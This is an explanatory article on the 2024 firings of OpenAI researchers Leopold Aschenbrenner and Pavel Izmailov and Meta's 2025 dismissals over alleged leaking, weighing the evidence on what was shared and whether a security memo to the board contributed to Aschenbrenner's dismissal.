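# Dismissals of AI developer employees over alleged leaking, 2024–2025

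## The firings at OpenAI and Meta and the terms needed to discuss them

In April 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. In February 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and also builds AI models, said it had dismissed about twenty employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. Dismissals over leaks are common, but the OpenAI case became a public argument because Aschenbrenner says a major reason for his firing was a memo he had sent to board members about the company's weak protection against theft, which OpenAI denies.

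The Information, a technology news site, broke the news of the OpenAI firings on about 11 April 2024. The reporters, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo, relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation and wrote that it was not clear what the two men had leaked. They described Aschenbrenner as a member of OpenAI's safety team and an ally of its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to force out the chief executive, Sam Altman. They did not write that this alliance was the reason for Aschenbrenner's firing. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team.

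The reporters had not said what was leaked, and others soon began to guess. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, an early follow-up, suggested that the leak concerned Q*, an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning that had reached the press the previous November. It inferred this from the two men's job descriptions, which fitted the project, and from Q* being the only major recent leak. Nothing in Aschenbrenner's later account supports the inference.

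Meta's dismissals became public with the company's cooperation. On 27 February 2025, Alex Heath of The Verge, another technology news site, quoted Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold as saying that an investigation had ended in "roughly 20" dismissals and that Meta expected more. *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information* (Roush, 2025) excerpted the story the same day. Meta did not disclose who the employees were, what they had passed on or to whom. Heath linked the search for leakers to a series of press stories about unannounced products and internal meetings, which makes journalists the most likely recipients, but this context came from Heath rather than Meta.

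The evidence is therefore lopsided in opposite ways. Meta put its reason on the record and withheld the facts that would let an outsider test it. OpenAI at first made no public statement, and most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner, who gave a long account of the firing on the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, on 4 June 2024. The account covers only his own case, not Izmailov's. (OpenAI fired three more safety researchers in 2026 over alleged sharing with an outside safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*; they published a letter answering the allegations, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.)

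### OpenAI before the firings

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later added a business, which the non-profit's board still controlled in 2023. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said the board did so because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever was one of the four remaining directors and the only one who worked at the company.

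Most of the staff sided with Altman and signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, unless the directors resigned and reversed the decision. Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures at first, including Sutskever's. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Aschenbrenner did not sign. He told Patel he thought the board should probably resign because it had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the letter did not demand an independent board.

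Sutskever's change of side looked baffling at the time, but he has since partly explained it under oath in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he confirmed considering action against Altman for at least a year before the vote. He had also prepared a 52-page document on Altman's alleged dishonesty at the board's request. He testified that he backtracked and signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

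Altman was back as chief executive within five days. In messages to staff, he and the new chair, Bret Taylor, named a three-person board that included neither Altman nor Sutskever. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and hoped to keep working with him. The new board then commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and on 8 March 2024 (Fortune, 2024) it announced that Altman would rejoin the board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers found that the old board removed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety or security. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. The new board also announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. Reports of the two firings followed about five weeks later.

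Both men had worked with the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to find ways to make AI systems follow human intentions even when the systems are much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) named Sutskever and Jan Leike as the team's leaders and Aschenbrenner as a contributor to the announcement. The company gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023) with ten others. The paper examines whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one.

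Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had received nothing close to the promised 20% of computing power, and one said that nobody had settled how to calculate the figure. Sutskever and Leike left on 14 May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, listed Aschenbrenner's firing with these and other departures and asked whether the company's safety staff was being hollowed out. The question is fair, but the other people on the list include some who resigned, at least one of them because of lost confidence in OpenAI. Their resignations are poor evidence of why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner.

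### What an American employer may do

Most employment in the United States is "at will", meaning either side may end it at any time without giving a reason. The exception is Montana, where employers need good cause after a probationary period. Individual contracts and union agreements can also restrict dismissals. Without such protections, an employer may dismiss someone over a suspected leak without proving it happened, even if the suspicion is wrong.

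Legislatures and courts have limited this freedom by forbidding certain reasons for dismissal. An employer may not dismiss a person for their race or religion, for instance, or for reporting a crime to the authorities. Arguments about a dismissal are therefore usually about the employer's actual reason, far more than whether that reason was a good one. Aschenbrenner accepts that employers generally have this freedom. He told Patel that OpenAI had "no obligation to keep me on staff" and that he would have found it reasonable for the company to part with him openly over their disagreements.

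A confidentiality agreement is a contract, usually signed on joining, in which an employee promises not to pass on the employer's non-public information. The promise normally outlasts the job. At an AI developer, the agreement would typically cover code, model designs, unpublished research, product plans and internal messages. It normally excludes information that is already public or that the employee learned elsewhere. General ideas about the field that an employee formed partly at work are harder to classify. Whether they belong to the company depends on the wording of the contract and, in practice, on what colleagues routinely do without objection. An at-will employer can dismiss an employee without proving that the ideas belong to the company, but would have to prove it to sue for breach of contract.

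### Leak, protected disclosure, retaliation

A **leak** is the passing of an employer's confidential information to someone not authorised to have it, whatever the motive. Sending a document to a friend at another company for comments is a leak if it contains confidential information and nobody with authority has approved the sharing, even though the word often suggests a tip to a journalist. Good intentions may still matter a great deal to how harshly an employer ought to respond.

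A **protected disclosure** is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish. To qualify, the report must be about a covered subject and go to a covered recipient. An employee who believes the company is breaking the law and tells a government agency will usually qualify. A report about something dangerous but legal may well not be covered because of its subject, even if the danger is serious.

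**Retaliation** means punishing an employee for raising a concern. The punishment can be dismissal, a formal warning or a lost promotion. Retaliation in this ordinary sense can be legal if the concern falls outside the categories protected by law.

A single act can be both a leak and a report of wrongdoing. Suppose an engineer at a carmaker sends the road-safety regulator a confidential file showing that managers falsified brake tests. The engineer has leaked the file, because the carmaker never approved its release, but has also reported a probable crime to the responsible authority. The law very likely protects that disclosure, so firing the engineer for it would be unlawful retaliation, even though the engineer did leak the file. If the engineer sends the same file to a newspaper instead, the act is still both a leak and a report of wrongdoing, but the legal protection is much weaker.

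### Two documents that the press ran together

Aschenbrenner's case involves two documents, and by his account only one of them left OpenAI. The **security memo** was about the company's protection against theft of its models and methods. He shared it with colleagues and then with board members, and says that human resources formally warned him for doing so. The **brainstorming document** was about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He shared it with three outside researchers, and OpenAI called this the leak. Sending the memo to board members was not a leak in the sense defined above, because they are entitled to the company's information. Aschenbrenner does not say that OpenAI called it one.

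The two are easy to confuse. Patel did so during the interview itself, remarking that OpenAI seemed to be treating the memo as part of the leak, as if the board were outsiders. Aschenbrenner corrected him: "the leak allegation was just about that document I shared for feedback." Several news reports nevertheless blurred the two:

- NDTV wrote that OpenAI had explicitly told Aschenbrenner that leaking the brainstorming document was the reason for his firing. As support it quoted a remark that he had made about the security memo.
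- Al-Sibai, in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, first put the firing down to the memo and then to documents shared "during a brainstorming session" with outsiders. Aschenbrenner described no such session, only a text that he wrote and sent out for comment.
- Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, covered the memo and left out the brainstorming document altogether. Morris cited The Information for a leak "to journalists", though the opening paragraphs of its story mention no journalists and Aschenbrenner speaks only of researchers.

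A reader of these versions could easily conclude that OpenAI fired a man for leaking a warning to his own board, which neither side claims. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* was more careful, describing the memo, the warning and the brainstorming document separately and in order, though its headline mentions only the board. A New York Times article, reprinted as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), also distinguished the memo from the "other information" that OpenAI accused him of leaking.

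### The order of events

The entries on the two documents follow Aschenbrenner's account, which gives mostly relative dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the superalignment team |
| About September 2023 | Aschenbrenner writes the brainstorming document, "a couple of months" after that announcement, and later shares it with three outside researchers |
| 2023, month unknown | Aschenbrenner writes the security memo; some weeks later, after a security incident, he shares it with board members and receives a formal warning |
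| 17 November 2023 | The board removes Altman |
| 20 November 2023 | 747 of 770 employees have signed the letter demanding Altman's return |
| 22 November 2023 | Altman is back as chief executive |
| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI announces Altman's return to the board |
| About 11 April 2024 | The Information reports the firing of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov |
| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave; OpenAI dissolves the superalignment team within days |
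| 4 June 2024 | Aschenbrenner gives his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Early July 2024 | The New York Times reveals a breach at OpenAI in early 2023; OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his departure |
| January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complains about leaks at a staff meeting, and the remarks leak |
| 27 February 2025 | Meta confirms about twenty dismissals |

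The date of the security incident is the hardest to establish. The New York Times identified the incident with a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees about that breach in April 2023. But in a statement quoted by CryptoSlate, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the breach had been "addressed and shared with our board" before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he was already an employee. If Bourgeois has the dates right, Aschenbrenner must have meant a different incident. A footnote to the podcast transcript also suggests this. It withdraws an earlier link because it was to the wrong incident, but does not identify the right one.

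## Whether the document OpenAI cited was a leak

Aschenbrenner does not deny sending the brainstorming document to people outside OpenAI. The dispute is over whether that was a leak, which requires that the information was confidential and that the recipients had no authority to receive it. An employer can fairly blame someone for a leak only if the person also knew, or should have known, that the sharing was not allowed, since people sometimes pass on secrets by accident or in the reasonable belief that they have permission.

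A researcher who sends out a secret file hoping to make AI safer has a good motive but still knows that the file is secret. The accusation is fair only if all three conditions hold.

### What Aschenbrenner says he sent

OpenAI told its employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He and others pressed the company to say what the leak was. According to his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (about two and a half hours in), the company's full answer was that he had leaked the brainstorming document, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. The document covered the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI, and he said it took him a day to write. He shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email account.

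He also said that he checked the text for sensitive material before sharing it, and removed a reference to a future computing cluster (a large group of chips that work together to train AI models) from the outside copy. A link to some internal slides stayed in. It did not work for people outside the company, though even a dead link can reveal something, such as the slides' title. By his account, OpenAI did not complain about the link and, when asked which information was confidential, pointed to a single line about plans for AGI by 2027–2028 and "not setting timelines for preparedness".

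Aschenbrenner is the only source for this account. The document does not appear to be public, and he did not name the three researchers. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment. A spokesperson later told Business Insider, as NDTV reported, that the company disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work". That statement is too general to count as a denial of what he said about the document. The lack of a specific denial is only slight evidence in his favour, because companies often refuse to discuss why they fired someone.

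### The line about 2027–2028

Aschenbrenner's defence is that the date was not secret. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly gave its superalignment team four years to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI much smarter than people follows human intentions. That deadline, July 2027, falls within the period named in the document. About three weeks after the announcement, in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the goal as one for "mid-2027". By Aschenbrenner's dating, he wrote the document about two months after the announcement, when both statements were already public.

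He told Patel Altman said this sort of thing in public all the time, but gave no example. He also thought Leike had mentioned it on a podcast "a couple of weeks ago". That does not fit the date of Filan's interview, so he may have meant a different interview.

Leike's interview also helps Aschenbrenner less directly. OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, make sure it was trustworthy, and then have it do most of the remaining work of aligning superintelligence. Working backwards from the team's deadline, Leike told Filan that the team would want to know by mid-2025, after two years, which techniques could align this automated researcher. By mid-2026, it would want to have mostly finished building it, "assuming the capabilities are there". An AI that does research about as well as people do is close to AGI, so one of OpenAI's senior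 researchers had publicly described a schedule on which something near AGI would exist before 2027. Someone who had heard the interview would not have been surprised to read the years 2027–2028.

Some of Aschenbrenner's defenders have overstated how much OpenAI had already made public. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), a blog post on the dispute, describes planning for AGI in 2027–2028 as the superalignment team's official public mission, and concludes that the document held no non-public information. But the mission was to solve a research problem by a certain date, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement when it expected AGI. In a footnote, it said that it was writing about superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher level of capability, and that it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop. The closest it came to a forecast was saying that superintelligence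 "could arrive this decade".

The four-year goal was a deadline for a safety measure, which can be set without predicting when the danger will come. Leike said he wanted a goal that was ambitious but achievable, and a solution that would still be useful if AI progressed very quickly. He said the project might take longer if progress was slow, and the team would have to change its plan if superintelligence looked likely to arrive sooner. An outsider who knew about the goal could not have worked out from it when OpenAI expected AGI. An internal planning date would have been more informative, and a competitor could have used it to guess how soon OpenAI meant to buy more computing power.

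The second half of the line is harder to defend, and Aschenbrenner did not try to in the interview, where he spoke only about the planning horizon. If the line meant that OpenAI had set no timelines for its preparedness work, it disclosed internal information that nobody could have learned from the four-year goal. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had not published such timelines, but not whether it had unpublished ones.

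A missing safety timetable is embarrassing rather than commercially valuable, but a confidentiality agreement normally covers non-public information of either kind. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks these agreements rule out any criticism of an AI company based on what a person observed while working there. OpenAI describes its agreements more narrowly in its public policy on raising concerns, which allows employees to raise concerns but not to reveal trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not have it, which is hardly true of a missing safety timetable. However, the policy is more recent than the document, and a contract can forbid more than a company chooses to emphasise in public.

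Whether the line was confidential depends heavily on its exact wording, but only Aschenbrenner's paraphrase is available. He may have been saying that OpenAI was planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and had set no timelines for preparedness, or he may have been proposing what it should plan for. He told Patel that the document contained his own ideas, and elsewhere in the interview he gave 2027–2028 as his own estimate of when AI would be as smart as the smartest experts. The line was probably confidential if it described OpenAI's actual planning, mainly because it would have disclosed the lack of preparedness timelines, but probably not if it gave only his opinion, even if outsiders might have mistaken that for a company plan.

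### Sharing norms at OpenAI

Confidential information can still be shared with an outsider if someone with authority allows it. Aschenbrenner says sharing safety ideas with outside researchers for feedback was "totally normal" at OpenAI then and happened all the time, but he does not say that anyone approved sharing this document.

If so, he may have had permission without asking for it, but common practices are not always permitted. Staff can reasonably treat a practice as permitted once their managers know about it and let it continue.

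*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the superalignment team's paper of December 2023, supports him. Its acknowledgements list 25 people who commented on earlier drafts, including several who worked outside OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, for instance, were at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. So the team sent unpublished work to outside researchers in the same year that Aschenbrenner wrote the brainstorming document. Its managers, Leike and Sutskever, must have known, because both co-wrote the paper.

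Outside comments on a draft research paper do not show that employees could send out documents like the brainstorming document. The team meant to publish the paper anyway, and OpenAI may have cleared the drafts before they went out. Aschenbrenner gives no sign that he meant to publish that document, which dealt with what the company would need to do in future.

The reactions of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues are also evidence, though weaker. He said that he had talked to a few dozen of them about the firing and that all of them thought it was insane. Mowshowitz retold this as several dozen former colleagues confirming that Aschenbrenner's outside discussions were within OpenAI's norms, which is more than Aschenbrenner claimed. The colleagues were reacting to his version of events, and he did not name any of them. Still, their disbelief would be strange if everyone at the company had understood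 such sharing to be forbidden.

In June 2024, Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, criticised an open letter that asked AI companies not to punish employees who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. He said the company's "unofficial-official policy" had always been to let employees warn about AGI in public as much as they liked, so long as they did not share confidential information. Aschenbrenner's account is consistent with that policy, since he says he removed the confidential part before sharing the document. But the policy as Achiam described it does not help decide whether a line about planning dates was confidential.

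A company's written rules can also differ from what it enforces. Barnes, writing about AI companies in general rather than this case, listed several informal ways they put pressure on people who criticise them, including becoming "stricter about enforcing confidentiality policies with you". If a company ignores most breaches of a rule and punishes a few, the text of the rule is a poor guide to what employees believed they could do.

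The norm may also have changed between the sharing and the firing. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, said the company had increasingly restricted published research, according to Fortune (2024). His complaint was about publication rather than private comments on drafts, so it is only indirect evidence. If OpenAI tightened its rules on informal sharing too, it may have judged Aschenbrenner in April 2024 by a stricter standard than the one he knew when he shared the document, though it would be fair to apply the earlier one.

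OpenAI could settle much of this from its own records. It found the document by searching Aschenbrenner's files, and it could also check what his teammates shared with outside addresses in the second half of 2023. If many of them sent out planning documents without their managers objecting, the three researchers were in practice authorized to see his. If nobody else did, his claim that this was normal would be wrong. Any written policy on outside review from that period would show whether he needed to ask first.

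The three recipients could also say whether other OpenAI employees had sent them similar documents, and whether they themselves had signed confidentiality agreements with the company. An outside researcher with such an agreement might have been entitled to see the document even if it was confidential.

For now the evidence leans modestly towards Aschenbrenner. The paper's acknowledgements fit what he says, and OpenAI has not publicly offered anything against it.

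### What Aschenbrenner should have known

The deleted reference to the cluster is useful but mixed evidence of what Aschenbrenner was thinking. He evidently cared about confidentiality, because he looked for sensitive material and took some out. But he also knew that he was starting from an internal text with secrets in it, and he decided by himself which parts were safe to send, when a more cautious employee would have asked a manager.

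He points out that he did not hide what he was doing. He used his work account and an ordinary shared document rather than, say, a screenshot. That is a good argument against deliberate leaking, since someone who expected trouble would probably have avoided a method that left a record with the employer. It is a weaker argument against carelessness, because a person who has not noticed a mistake may not hide it.

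There is little reason to think a careful researcher in his place would have noticed a problem with the date, given the four-year goal and Leike's public comments on it. The missing timelines should have concerned him more, if the line described OpenAI's real position. If his account is accurate and complete, OpenAI can reasonably say, at worst, that he misjudged one line in a document he sent to three people. That would strictly be a leak, but a minor one. This judgement would change if the document contained more than he has described, though it would be odd for OpenAI to name the weaker item if it had a stronger one.

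### The disputed GPU remark

A separate allegation would be far more serious if true. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...*, a profile for Fortune, Goldman (2025) reported that, according to several researchers, Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, how many GPUs OpenAI had during a conversation at a holiday party. GPUs are the chips used to train and run AI models, and Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers. Two people said they had overheard the remark, and others recalled being surprised at how casually Aschenbrenner had shared something so sensitive.

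Both men deny the account through spokespeople. Aschenbrenner's representative called it entirely false and said that he often discusses trends in the growth of AI systems, but using public information. Someone listening in might have mistaken a public estimate of OpenAI's chips for an inside figure. The two witnesses are anonymous, and Goldman does not say what number they heard, so nobody can check whether it was already public.

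If the exchange took place as described, there would be little doubt that it was a leak. The number of chips a company has is a good indication of the models it can train, so competitors would like to know it. There is no suggestion that OpenAI had authorised Wang to have the figure. Aschenbrenner could not easily claim he didn't know that information about OpenAI's computing power was sensitive, because by his own account he had removed a reference to a future cluster from the brainstorming document.

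Nobody has publicly disputed that he shared the brainstorming document, but there is disagreement over whether it was a leak. The dispute about the remark to Wang is over whether he made it, since it would clearly have been a leak.

The party story does not show that OpenAI was right about the document, even if it suggests that Aschenbrenner was careless with secrets. Goldman states that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the firing. Even if Aschenbrenner did tell Wang the number, that would not make a line about AGI planning any more confidential, or the three researchers any less entitled to read it.

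### The allegation against Izmailov

In Izmailov's case there is no document or remark to examine. The first report, by The Information, did not specify what he had leaked, and nobody has done so since. OpenAI did not immediately respond when The Logic, a Canadian news site, asked about the firings (Hemmadi, 2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*). The company appears to have made no later statement about what it thinks he shared.

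Izmailov does not appear to have discussed the allegation in public either. In his online biography, he describes his work at OpenAI, including a contribution to its o1 models, but gives no reason for leaving. In January 2026 he gave a long interview to the podcaster Matt Turck. The show notes for Turck (2026), *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated*, list a segment comparing OpenAI's culture with those of Anthropic and universities, but none about his dismissal.

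His silence, even next to Aschenbrenner's detailed defence, is evidence of guilt only if a guilty person would be more likely than an innocent one to stay silent. It could still be weak evidence. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 90% of guilty people and 80% of innocent people would say nothing in his position. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability of guilt at only about 53%.

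Izmailov might have kept quiet even if he were innocent. To rebut the charge in detail, he might have to describe information that OpenAI considers confidential, which could itself break his agreement with the company. A public denial would also alert future employers to an accusation that many may have forgotten or never heard. OpenAI's silence is just as hard to interpret. The company would want to avoid repeating a secret if he had leaked one, but it would also want to avoid drawing attention to a weak case.

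Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI fired both men for leaking information to journalists. Aschenbrenner's account contradicts this in his own case, and there is no public evidence for it in Izmailov's. The Decoder's guess about Q* fits Izmailov a little better than Aschenbrenner because Izmailov worked on reasoning, but that shows at most that he might have had access to the information, as many of his colleagues would have.

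The Information's unnamed source said OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and Aschenbrenner later confirmed this. That makes it more likely that the source was also right that OpenAI accused Izmailov of leaking. It does not show whether the accusation was true or whether the two cases were connected. The men had worked on the same team, written a paper together and been named in the same news story, but Aschenbrenner's description of his own alleged leak does not involve Izmailov.

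## Whether the security memo caused the firing

Even if the brainstorming document was a leak, OpenAI may have had other reasons for firing Aschenbrenner. He says the security memo was "a major reason", and OpenAI says it was not. They disagree partly about what happened and perhaps partly about what counts as a reason, because "the cause of a dismissal" can mean at least four different things.

A **sole cause** is the only thing that led to the dismissal. A **but-for cause** is a factor without which the dismissal would not have happened, and a dismissal can have several. A **contributing factor** played some part in the decision, even if other factors would have been enough without it. A **pretext** is a stated reason that hides the real one.

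In football, a referee sends off a player who gets two yellow cards in a match. Each card is a but-for cause of the sending-off, because the player would have stayed on the pitch with only one, so neither is the sole cause. If the player had also argued with the referee, and this made the referee keener to show the second card for a foul that deserved one anyway, the arguing would be a contributing factor. The second foul would be a pretext, even though it really happened, if the referee wanted the player gone and would have ignored the same foul from anyone else.

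Aschenbrenner's account describes something close to two yellow cards. Much of the press coverage describes a pretext.

### The memo, the warning and the investigation

Aschenbrenner said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wrote the security memo in 2023 because he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithmic secrets or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let a thief run it without paying to train it). He said he showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, and that most of them found it helpful. He said a major security incident a few weeks later worried him enough to send the memo to a couple of board members.

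He says the leadership made it clear within days that they were very unhappy about this. He added that the board had "apparently" hassled them about security, so he may have known this only second-hand. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. By his account, the HR person also told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He admits he was probably not at his most diplomatic.

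Aschenbrenner kept his job at first. OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him, and he recalls Sutskever writing in support that the company was lucky to have him. Then a lawyer took him aside for a conversation that "quickly turned adversarial". In his interview with Patel, he said this had happened a little over a month earlier. They seem to have recorded the interview about a week after Sutskever and Leike left on 14 May 2024. The Information reported the firing on about 11 April, so the conversation with the lawyer probably took place days, or at most a few weeks, before OpenAI fired him.

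The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, AGI, how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board removed Altman. OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. It had found the brainstorming document by going through all his digital files from his time at the company.

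The leak was the main allegation and the one OpenAI gave its staff, but Aschenbrenner mentions two others. The first was that he had not been forthcoming in the investigation, because he could not at first remember who had received the brainstorming document and said only that he had discussed the ideas with some outside researchers. He replies that he had written the document quickly, more than six months earlier. The second was that he had engaged on policy in a way the company disliked. He had told a couple of outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project. OpenAI also cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier.

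OpenAI accused him of being unforthcoming about who had seen the document, so somebody must have asked him about this before the firing. His list of the lawyer's questions is therefore incomplete, and the investigation was at least partly about leaks. He does not make clear whether the question came before or after the search of his files. If OpenAI asked first, it was probably already looking for a leak, but if it searched first, it may have been looking for anything it could use against him.

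The policy charge is more awkward for OpenAI. A prediction that governments will take over AGI is a political opinion and seems unlikely to contain confidential information. If OpenAI did give this as a ground for dismissal, it was objecting to what he said to outsiders even when he revealed no secrets.

### A firing and not a warning

Aschenbrenner's claim about the memo rests mostly on one remark he attributes to OpenAI, that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked whether this meant sharing the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner specified "the warning I'd gotten for the security memo", and he repeated the correction a few minutes later.

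Taken at face value, the remark says what would have happened if he had leaked the document with a clean record. OpenAI would have given him a warning. With the prior warning already on his record, it fired him. His account implies four possible outcomes:

| | He shares the brainstorming document | He does not share it |
|---|---|---|
| **He has the prior warning** | OpenAI fires him | He keeps his job |
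| **He has no prior warning** | OpenAI warns him | He keeps his job |

The prior warning was therefore a but-for cause of the penalty, and so was sending the memo to the board, because he would not have been warned otherwise. The brainstorming document was also a but-for cause. OpenAI did not fire him over the memo in 2023, and nothing he reports suggests that it would have done so in April 2024 without a new offence. The right-hand column is partly a guess, since OpenAI might have found another reason to fire him, but on his own evidence the memo was not the sole cause.

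The correction from "the security memo" to "the warning" matters because many employers discipline people in steps, with a heavier penalty for a second offence whatever the first one was. If OpenAI was simply counting offences, a warning for constantly missing meetings would have had the same effect, and the people who decided to fire him may not have been thinking about security at all. He still would not have been fired without the memo, but the fault, if there was any, would lie mainly with whoever gave him the warning in 2023.

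Most press summaries do not fit this account well. Transformer's headline attributes the firing to his raising concerns with the board, while the article calls the episode a contributing factor. The article's description is too weak for what he reports, because a contributing factor need not change the outcome. SecurityWeek wrote that OpenAI had fired him "ostensibly for leaking information (but more likely because of the memo)", which treats the two as alternatives, although in his account both were necessary. According to Goldman, he argued that the memo was "the real reason for his dismissal", but he did not go that far in the interview. He did tell the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the dismissal was politically motivated, but that could refer to several quarrels besides the memo.

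All of this depends on whether Aschenbrenner reported the remark accurately. He was quoting from memory more than a month later, and nobody else has confirmed it. The remark would have been slightly careless, since it gives a dismissed employee an argument that the firing was retaliation. But a manager who thought the first warning was justified might see nothing wrong with it, and "you have already had a warning" is an ordinary explanation for a harsher penalty. Aschenbrenner also passed up a chance to make the story more dramatic when he corrected his friend Patel's suggestion that the memo was part of the alleged leak. His version is probably close to what OpenAI told him.

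### Was the leak a pretext?

A more serious accusation is that OpenAI had already decided to fire Aschenbrenner and went looking for an excuse. He does not quite say this, although Transformer remarked that his account suggests it. The best evidence is the order of events. By his account, a lawyer questioned him about his opinions and loyalty, and the leak turned up in a search of everything he had written or stored at work. Most people who have spent a year at a company have probably broken some rule in writing, so a full search of an unpopular employee's files will often find something. The leak was also rather minor, at least as he describes it.

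But The Information reported Izmailov's firing at the same time, also for alleged leaking, and there is no sign that he had written to the board about security. OpenAI may have been running a general leak inquiry, in which searching files would have been routine. Questions about loyalty would also make some sense, because a disloyal employee is more likely to leak. It is harder to explain why a lawyer looking for a leak would ask whether the government should be involved in AGI, unless the suspected leak was about that. Both men had worked with the superalignment team, so a search for leakers and a search for Sutskever's supporters could easily have led to the same two people.

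The promotion is some evidence against a long-standing plan to remove him. He does not say whether it came after the prior warning. If it did, OpenAI was not holding the memo against him much at that point. However, the praise came from Sutskever, who was no longer on the board by the time of the firing.

Izmailov's case also bears on whether OpenAI would have fired Aschenbrenner without the memo. If Izmailov had no earlier warning and OpenAI fired him anyway, the company was willing to dismiss people for a first leak and might have dismissed Aschenbrenner for one too. This inference holds only if the two alleged leaks were about equally serious, and OpenAI has never said what it thinks Izmailov shared.

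OpenAI's more recent conduct is a poor guide to the penalty it would normally have chosen in 2024. It said that it fired three safety researchers in 2026 for a "breach of trust", while they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini reported that the three had been involved in the investigation of a hack connected with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dispute is similar to the 2024 one, but OpenAI could have become stricter about outside sharing in the two and a half years between them.

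### Whether OpenAI's denial can also be true

In response to the New York Times in early July 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised "and this did not lead to his separation". Bedigan (2024), in *Hacker infiltrated OpenAI's messaging system and 'stole details' about AI tech*, quoted a longer version of the statement, in which OpenAI disputes claims including "his characterizations of our security".

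She did not deny that HR had warned him, or that someone at OpenAI had explained the firing as he reports. Goldman later wrote that OpenAI also disputed his claims about the circumstances of his departure, but the words Bedigan quotes are about the company's work and security. So the denial may contradict his account less than it first appears.

Both accounts can be true if "lead to" is read narrowly. OpenAI could hold that the leak led to the firing because it started the disciplinary case, and that the prior warning affected only the choice of penalty. Similarly, a judge might send a burglar with an earlier conviction to prison but only fine a first offender. The burglary led to the prison sentence, but a full explanation of the sentence would also include the earlier conviction.

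The other way is to separate the concern from how he raised it, since employers have a legitimate interest in how concerns are raised. Someone can be right about a security flaw and still deserve a warning, for example for insulting the security team or emailing a list of unfixed weaknesses to people who did not need it. If the prior warning was for something like that, OpenAI did not punish him for his concern, and its statement is more than technically true.

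Aschenbrenner says that the warning was for sharing the memo with the board. Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command. That complaint is reasonable in most of a company, because managers need to know what their staff are telling other departments. It is much weaker when the recipient is the board, whose job is to supervise the executives. If a board hears about problems only from executives, it will not hear about the ones they want to keep quiet. Aschenbrenner had also shown the memo to some of the leadership before he sent it to any director.

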